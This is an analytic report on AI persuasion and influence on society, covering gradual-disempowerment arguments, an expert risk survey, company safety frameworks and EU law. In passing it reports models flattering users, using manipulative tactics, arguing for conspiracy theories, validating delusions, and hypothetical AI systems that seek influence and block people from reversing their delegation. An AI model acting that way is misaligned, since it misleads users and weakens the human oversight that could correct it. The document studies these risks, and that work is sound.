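The proxies that feeds and assistants optimize already differ from what people want, since clicks can reward outrage and thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people will become unable to correct this. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, so the withdrawal neither refutes nor supports the argument. A long record of these problems getting harder to fix would be better evidence, but the record for sycophancy is short and mixed.

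Christiano also doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the appearance of prosperity is easy to measure. Some countries might restrict AI, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. The argument depends heavily on that forecast, because a country that restricted AI without falling far behind would give others an example to copy.

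*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. It summarises the danger as optimising a measure well past the point where it matches what people want. Today's feeds may have reached that point for some users, but the full argument requires AI systems that can out-reason the people trying to correct them. The second half of Christiano's post also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to the threat from autonomous agents.

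### Persuasion tools and collective reasoning

Kokotajlo (2020) made a more modest argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, a post labelled as speculation:

1. Progress in AI will probably improve persuasion tools faster than people's defences against them.
2. Political and religious movements will use the tools to win converts and to keep their own members loyal.
3. The largest movements will have the most money and data for building tools, so fewer and stronger ideologies will remain.
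4. A society divided in this way is worse at noticing and solving problems.

Conclusion: wars, revolutions and failures to control dangerous AI become more likely.

Kokotajlo expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", where collective epistemology means how well a society works out what is true. Kokotajlo gave a 5% probability that this problem matters more than AI alignment. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said it was a mistake to use "AI takeover" in the post's title, but maintained that an ideology that conquered the world with AI tools could count as an unusual kind of takeover.

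Even a small decline in public reasoning can matter. Suppose the chance of a world war is 1% a year and poorer public reasoning raises it to 1.1%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war rises from 39.5% to 42.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why Kokotajlo calls persuasion tools a risk factor, since the tools could make a catastrophe more likely without causing one by themselves.

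Experiments since 2020 support part of the argument. AI models have become highly persuasive in conversation, but most of the effect fades within months. The prediction of fewer ideologies looks doubtful because small groups could build persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues needed only a small open model to build one. Kokotajlo accepted a reader's suggestion that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave.

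The least tested step is from persuasive conversations to worse reasoning across a society. Kokotajlo considered whether truth would win if every side had powerful tools, but judged it unlikely given two decades of the internet. The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues give some reason for hope, but truth had a clear advantage with GPT-4o only when the researchers told the model to be accurate. That advantage may therefore depend on developers choosing to require accuracy.

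### Small harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes harms that people usually regard as social problems and asks whether they could combine into an existential one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI causes many limited harms, including manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so a harm in one area can spread and grow.
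3. As harms build up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
4. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived sets off failures in many areas at once.

Conclusion: civilisation could collapse beyond recovery without any superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and compares it with decisive risk, using systems analysis, a method that traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts. There are three main differences:

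| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the disturbance starts | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| How it spreads | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| How it develops | It accelerates in one direction | Damage builds up and interacts until society can no longer correct it |

An invented example shows why the loss of self-correction matters so much. Score the damage to a country's institutions from 0 to 50, where 50 means that they no longer work. Each year AI adds some new damage, and the country repairs

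0.1 × damage × (1 − damage/50)

The term in brackets makes repair less effective as damage grows, because damaged courts, newspapers and ministries have to do the repairing.

| New damage each year | Level at which damage settles | Level above which repair can't keep up | Largest sudden shock the country can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| More than 1.25 | None | None | None |

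When yearly damage rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the country still looks stable, but the shock needed to destroy it shrinks to a third of its earlier size. If the country instead repaired a fixed 10% of the damage each year, it would settle at 8 or 12 points of damage and return there after any shock. The argument therefore depends on whether harm weakens a society's ability to repair itself, and by how much.

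Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Mediating systems weaken the response to the disaster but don't start it. Because the trigger is enormous, it is hard to tell from the scenario whether a modest shock could have the same result.

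The weakest step is the claim that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Connections between countries also carry help, such as vaccines and emergency loans.

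### Losing influence over economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest argument. It concludes that large institutions serve people at least as much because the institutions need them as because of voting or consumer choice.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately and because they can't function without human work and cooperation.
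2. AI will increasingly replace that work and cooperation, because firms and countries that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
3. People therefore lose influence, and AI becomes better at pursuing whatever these systems already reward at people's expense.
4. Losses in one system cause losses in the others.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case might not survive.

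About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, but Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. In culture, an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

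Losses spread between these systems because any kind of power can be used to gain another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A government that controls AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation also gains power over what they hear.

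Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but AI makes a growing share of the decisions, and a more severe one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and basic goods become unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the economic route to the severe outcome, in which AI takes over paid work and people can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

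Only part of this argument concerns mediating systems. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice still works, pays taxes and votes, so the economic and political steps mostly require AI that replaces people. Feeds, AI companions and AI-written news matter mainly in culture, where they could change what people want or make organising harder. These systems could make gradual disempowerment harder to resist, but probably couldn't cause it alone.

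The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a stable democracy, probably in part because it was one long before it found oil. Established institutions can evidently survive when the state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people's work, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a state no longer did.

### From widespread harm to irreversible harm

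Sienicki and Sienicki say that for disempowerment to become permanent, people would first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful control, and finally lose every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone isn't enough, because people may still have the right to overrule a system, alternatives to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. None of the four arguments shows that all of these safeguards would disappear, although all but Kokotajlo's give reasons why they might.

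The AI systems, or whoever controls them, could become too powerful to oppose. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with automated police and surveillance could prevent protests before they began, without needing soldiers who might refuse to fire. These are serious obstacles to reversing AI's influence, but they come from agents and automated weapons, so we can learn little about them from evidence about chatbots and feeds.

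Dependence on an AI system is an obstacle to reversing its influence, even if nobody resists the change. A hospital that has used a decision aid for 20 years may have no staff who can work without it. Stopping would be slow and expensive, but people can retrain, and countries have rebuilt whole professions after wars. Dependence makes harm permanent only if people can't keep essential services running while they relearn the skills.

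Influence could also leave people with no wish to reverse it. If feeds and AI companions gradually changed what people valued, later generations might approve of the result, much as Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example was content with his conspiracy theories after his conversion. This route to permanence involves mediating systems most directly. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that models and users could entrench each other's false beliefs, which is one way it might happen.

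The effects on opinion measured so far are far from permanent, although an assistant used every day could keep renewing them. It is also hard to say when a lasting change in values is a loss. Many people now hold views on slavery or women's rights that their ancestors would have rejected, and few would want to change back. To call a change in values a catastrophe, a critic has to show that it lasted and that it either came about by weakening people's ability to reason or made their lives worse.

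Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", which is a weaker claim than saying it could never be reversed. They also say that people can still intervene, although nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their case is therefore best read as a warning that recovery could keep getting harder, with no clear point at which it becomes too hard.

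### Would societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend that looks smooth in these scenarios may stop or reverse.

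The history of tobacco supports this objection, although Kulveit and colleagues use it to show how companies gain political power. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11% in 2023. Courts, taxes, advertising rules and changing attitudes eventually reduced smoking despite opposition from a rich industry. But this took decades, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. The public could also rally around a measurable harm, which Christiano suspects may be missing with AI.

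Jedlička's criticism goes a little too far. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, but expects governments to respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation at length, and argue that it could backfire or put a country at a disadvantage. So the disagreement is about whether opposition would work. Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome either, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social conflict, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it.

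The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, even when the technology improves quickly. They also expect people to stay in control, with more jobs consisting of supervising AI. Slow change gives governments time to notice problems and pass laws.

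Kulveit and colleagues would reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. Supervision would protect people only if supervisors could keep up, and a company that supervised its AI closely might lose business to one that didn't. A gradual process can also be dangerous, because people may miss many chances to stop it if each step looks worthwhile. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. More than a billion people adopted chatbots within a few years, but using a chatbot every week is very different from letting it run a company.

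The normal-technology view is a weaker objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Kokotajlo notes that some people blame the printing press for helping to cause Europe's religious wars, and radio for helping violent totalitarian movements. Both were normal technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding among the risks of AI, so a person can accept their view and still worry about feeds and chatbots.

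Another objection is that nobody can test these arguments. Falling trust in institutions fits accumulative risk, but a supporter can also call any recovery temporary. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic, and proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early signs of instability. This only partly answers the objection, because a simulation's result depends on how strong its designer assumes the connections are, as the invented example of the damaged country shows.

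Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people create. These figures could show human influence shrinking, but not whether people could regain it. Organisations could test this on a small scale by switching off a decision aid for a month, or replacing its supplier, and recording what went wrong. If a hospital couldn't manage this, that would suggest it had become dependent on the aid or its supplier.

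### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against it. These five risks had the highest average severity:

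| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts thought false information was clearly less likely than dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe, but they rated its average severity almost the same (3.44 versus 3.49 on a five-point scale). They evidently expected it to cause serious harm more often than extreme harm. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell below 10% if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. OpenAI also considers persuasion less dangerous than some other capabilities, and does not consider its harms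 severe enough for its safety framework to cover.

The 12.8% figure covers only AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, which is only part of the influence of mediating systems. Deliberate disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and overreliance on AI were separate categories, and persuasion and manipulation were also counted among the dangerous capabilities. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 22.1% included disinformation and 21.6% included the loss of a shared reality, about as many as chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance ranked eighth on that list but only 20th for severity.

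The percentages are probably too high to take literally. The participants study AI risks for a living, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But a cyberattack is easier to imagine than a slow social change, so the experts may have underestimated the gradual risks relative to the others.

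The survey also counted harm that society could recover from as a "catastrophe", as long as it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm to society. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening civilisation. The definition included the global collapse of democracy too, so an expert who feared a costly financial panic and one who feared lasting tyranny could have given the same answer. To learn what experts think about irreversible harm, researchers would have to ask them how long recovery would take and what could prevent it.

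## How do AI companies' safety frameworks treat influence on people?

Many companies that build the most capable models publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the harms they consider severe. The framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each, it sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before it releases a model that reaches that level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. For example, OpenAI included persuasion in its framework in 2023, removed it in 2025 and partly restored it in a second document in 2026.

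### OpenAI's 2023 levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI was worried about cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce it for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined most of the levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match:

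| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | Like a typical opinion piece, or a chat with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for biased journalism, campaigns to raise turnout, and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

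Under its safety framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as medium risk, just above the threshold between low and medium.

Current models are probably above "medium". In the 2026 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, while randomly chosen members of the public moved it by 4.7. It is harder to say whether the models reach "high", because the framework doesn't define how far a country-wide change agent moves people. A president or a religious leader also persuades through fame and years of trust, which a short chat with a stranger doesn't test.

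### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks: each had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but didn't say which ones. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

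OpenAI would stop assessing its models for persuasion before releasing them, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse.

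The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks that it studies but doesn't yet track. Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, which was that the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Meta had proposed that criterion first. Mowshowitz accepted part of the reasoning behind it, since a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But the objection is that persuasion may not be such a harm:

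1. People can reverse a harm only if they recognise it and want to stop it.
2. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing is wrong, or that they shouldn't intervene.

Conclusion: a company can't rely on correcting dangerous persuasion after it begins, so it should watch for the capability in advance.

The evidence on current models supports OpenAI's position. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, and people whom a chatbot had misled about conspiracy theories changed their minds when researchers corrected the misinformation. Even a much more persuasive model would probably leave some people unconvinced, such as rival companies or journalists, who could raise the alarm. But a preparedness framework is meant for models that don't exist yet, and these results provide little evidence about them. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI left persuasion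 out of its research categories is hard to rebut, because including it would have committed the company only to studying the risk and sharing its findings where feasible.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticized OpenAI on different grounds. She told Goldman and Kahn that the company had ignored context. Persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, for example, or to people in authoritarian states. A threshold of thousands of deaths isn't designed to detect serious harm to a small group.

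### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's Preparedness Framework also remains in force. The new document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, which it defines to include influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

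For cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing ability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It has no tiers for manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. OpenAI thinks many manipulation risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand.

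The lack of tiers matters because OpenAI reviews tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It promises not to deploy a model whose risk is too high, but it hasn't said what manipulation result would be too high.

### What a single-incident threshold can register

The framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. Its one numerical example, which follows California's law, is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". These figures are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so the main obstacle to counting the harms of mediating systems becomes the single-incident requirement rather than the size of the harm.

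Some harms from influence would meet that requirement. AI-run accounts could spread a false report of a bank's collapse and start a run that costs $1 billion. A military decision aid could contribute to a strike as deadly as the one on the school in Minab, which killed about 120 children.

Harm is easier to miss when it is spread across many users. If an assistant with 1.2 billion users contributed to one extra death a year for every 10 million of them, it would contribute to 120 deaths a year. That is more than twice the threshold, but each death may count as a separate incident. If the assistant steered 20 million people towards insurance that cost each of them $60 too much, they would lose $1.2 billion in total, and few would notice. Secret manipulation might also decide an election without causing any deaths or financial losses.

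Whether the effects of influence reach OpenAI's figures for severe harm depends largely on what counts as an incident. If a faulty update harmed many users in one week, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have done, OpenAI could reasonably count the update as one incident and add up the harm. It would be harder to count a slant that had lasted for years as one incident. The figures are only an example, so OpenAI can also consider other severe harms, including the damage to democratic processes mentioned in its definition of manipulation.

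A template framework from METR (2025) defines systemic risk more broadly, as large-scale harm to people's health, security or basic rights, or to society as a whole. This can include gradual harm and a manipulated election. The drawback is that harm to society is harder to measure than deaths, so people can disagree indefinitely about whether it has become large enough.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

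Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result.

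If a model reaches this level, the company has to write a safety case, a detailed argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal body must accept that argument before the company releases the model publicly, and the company may revise it later based on monitoring. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, because manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI used similar reasoning about society's role to justify leaving persuasion out of its framework.

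The company's manipulation threshold covers only misuse, so it doesn't apply to flattery that a model learned by accident. In April 2026 the company added lower warning levels for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It still describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies its framework. In a study of 610 people in the UK, with a design like that of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than information cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results were far below the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

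Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. This didn't count towards the threshold because the framework covers only outcome harm, not process harm. Leaving out process harm is defensible in a framework about severe harm, since the tactics often seem to add little persuasion. But it means a model can become more manipulative between versions without this affecting whether the company may release it.

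### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

In October 2024, Anthropic said persuasion wasn't yet understood well enough to include in the commitments of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 and written for a California law, covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic's most detailed rules on influence are in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its model Claude should behave. Claude is supposed to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The constitution also says that a model that nudges everyone towards its own views can affect society far more than one person can. Such rules can guide training, but they don't guarantee how the model will behave. Claude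 Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, argued effectively for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues gave it permission to invent evidence.

xAI's framework of August 2025 had two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. The current one, from xAI (2026), adds harmful manipulation and takes the term from the EU's code of practice. It then describes specific measures against weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none against manipulation.

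xAI's test for manipulation is also weak. The only one in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is MakeMeSay, a word game in which the model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret word without using the word or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games and the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI called the game "particularly simple" and concluded that Grok 4.20 didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

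A low score on MakeMeSay is poor evidence that a model can't persuade people. No people take part in the game, and winning it requires different skills from changing a person's beliefs. Grok 4 scored 13% but was one of the models that effectively promoted conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

xAI tests for sycophancy separately, as a loss-of-control risk. In simulated conversations with users who held persistent delusions, Grok 4.20 validated the delusions 2% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. But when xAI took real users' questions and added opposite opinions to them, the model's answers still differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, about the same as for Grok 4.

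The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for persuasion. Meta updated it that July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The licence terms for Meta's Llama models prohibit using them for disinformation, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model where Meta can't monitor its use. Frameworks for frontier models don't address the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram, through which Meta influences far more people.

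### Testing before release or monitoring after it

One argument for monitoring is that persuasion is hard to test in advance. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said so, and called the risk more amorphous than that of a chemical attack. The same skill can help a doctor persuade a patient to take medicine or a fraudster empty the patient's bank account. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that a model's success at manipulation in one domain didn't predict its success in another, and warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

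Companies that monitor how people use a model can notice, for example, that 200 accounts are asking for similar posts about one election, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Monitoring can also find rare problems, such as the severe potential for reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in roughly one in 1,300 Claude conversations.

Monitoring begins only once people are using the model, and the company usually controls the data. The company may see a propagandist use the model to write a message without learning whether anyone believed it. It also has no comparison group, so it can't easily tell whether the model changed users' opinions or attracted people who already held them. Monitoring for misuse by users won't detect a slant that comes from the company itself.

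A test before release can still prevent harm, and it can use random assignment to isolate the model's effect. Some tests are also cheap to run. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measures how often models agree to argue for harmful or conspiratorial positions. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics. In a later round, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. Outsiders ran this test on released models, but a developer could run it before release. The test measures attempts, so measuring effects would still require studies with people.

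How many people such a study needs depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is

people needed in each group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

which gives about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The single open conversation in the study by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.36, so about 125 people in each group would be enough. Their secret campaign had an effect of only 0.034, which would require about 14,000 in each. A company can therefore test for strong persuasion before release at modest cost, but an ordinary laboratory study will miss a slight influence on everyone.

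To detect that, a company could release a new version in stages, giving it to a random share of consenting users while the rest keep the old one, and survey both groups about their beliefs after a few weeks. This would provide a control group, as an experiment does, while studying people's ordinary use of the service, as monitoring does. A service with a billion users could easily find 28,000 participants.

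## Which laws apply to these systems, and how well do they fit?

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with AI's influence on people piecemeal. Each law has a trigger, a fact that must be true before the law applies, such as a large number of users or a serious injury. The trigger largely decides which harms the law can reach:

| Trigger | Main examples | Harm it can reach | Harm it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
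| Number of users | EU Digital Services Act | A large service's effects on elections, news media, health and children | Harm from smaller services, and possibly from ordinary chat |
| Technique and harm | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Manipulation that seriously harms someone | Slight influence on many people, and persuasion by honest argument |
| Model capability | EU code of practice, California's frontier AI law | In the EU, large-scale manipulation using the most capable models | Influence from feeds and small models, and in California most persuasion |
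| Type of product | California's SB 243, China's rules on human-like AI | Suicide, sexual content shown to children and, in China, dependence | Influence from feeds, search answers and writing aids |
| False claims or injury | State and private lawsuits | Harm that a court can trace to a company's conduct | Harm that nobody notices or can prove |

### Large services in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, without requiring proof that a service has harmed anyone. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search already had the same duties, but ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*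 by the law firm Burges Salmon.

OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this figure covers only people who used ChatGPT's web search, so the full audience is larger.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet ChatGPT's new obligations under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, take steps to reduce them and submit to independent audits. It must also give vetted researchers access to internal data, publish an archive of its advertisements and offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules.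 Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Of these laws, the DSA is the best suited to slow effects spread over many people. Its risk categories include harm to elections, public debate, the variety of news media, and mental well-being. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its second yearly report on systemic risks that risks to public debate come from a service's design and large-scale use, not from individual content. A slant too small to matter in one answer could therefore count as a systemic risk if it recurs in millions of answers.

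The drawback is vagueness. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, although the AI Act does, as the media research centre CMPF notes. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values that companies must protect as vaguely defined and contestable. A company that has to assess its own effect on "civic discourse" can largely choose what to measure, and it may choose something easy, such as the number of false posts it removed.

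Companies must also assess risks before launching any function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies update their models so often. For example, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more flattering but added no obvious new function, so OpenAI could have argued that the duty didn't apply.

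The threshold also leaves out small services. A companion app with 5 million EU users would avoid the strictest duties even if many of those users became dependent on it.

### Does ordinary chat count?

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, while calling it a "hybrid service" because it can both converse and search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) illustrates what this designation may leave out. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for, even though that conversation has more potential to influence a vote.

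Past designations give some support to a narrow reading. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, which had 51.7 million monthly EU users, PPC Land reports. Snapchat was designated for its social network, not its messaging service, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Before the decision on ChatGPT, the legal scholar Joan Barata warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

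The argument for a broader reading relies on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. The Commission also said that designation lets it investigate related systems, but did not say whether these include chat.

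The broader reading is more practical. ChatGPT can search without the user asking, so one conversation can mix answers that use search with answers that don't. Under the narrow reading, a false claim about a candidate might fall under the DSA if the model found it on a website, but not if it learned the claim in training. A company could then reduce its legal duties by having its assistant search less often, which would probably make the answers less accurate.

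The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a platform, the category for social media. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Stan argues that this designation would have implied that the chatbot's answers are other people's content.

### What the new duties could reveal

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. Users on the free and cheapest paid plans see "sponsored" cards beneath ChatGPT's answers, matched to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each advertisement, which would show whether a company can ask to advertise in conversations where someone describes symptoms or a family quarrel. OpenAI may argue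 that the DSA requires this disclosure only for advertisements aimed at particular groups of people.

The rule on profiling is also hard to apply to a chatbot. OpenAI might satisfy it by letting users turn off the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. Memory made ChatGPT's election answers lean slightly towards the user's own party, and turning it off could remove that slant too. But Olaizola Rosenblat notes that people can reveal their job, health and politics in a single conversation, and the assistant uses those details in its later replies.

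Access to data could matter more than either rule. Vetted researchers can request internal data if their work helps to detect or understand a systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Agarwal and Sen studied a similar question with only a browser extension.

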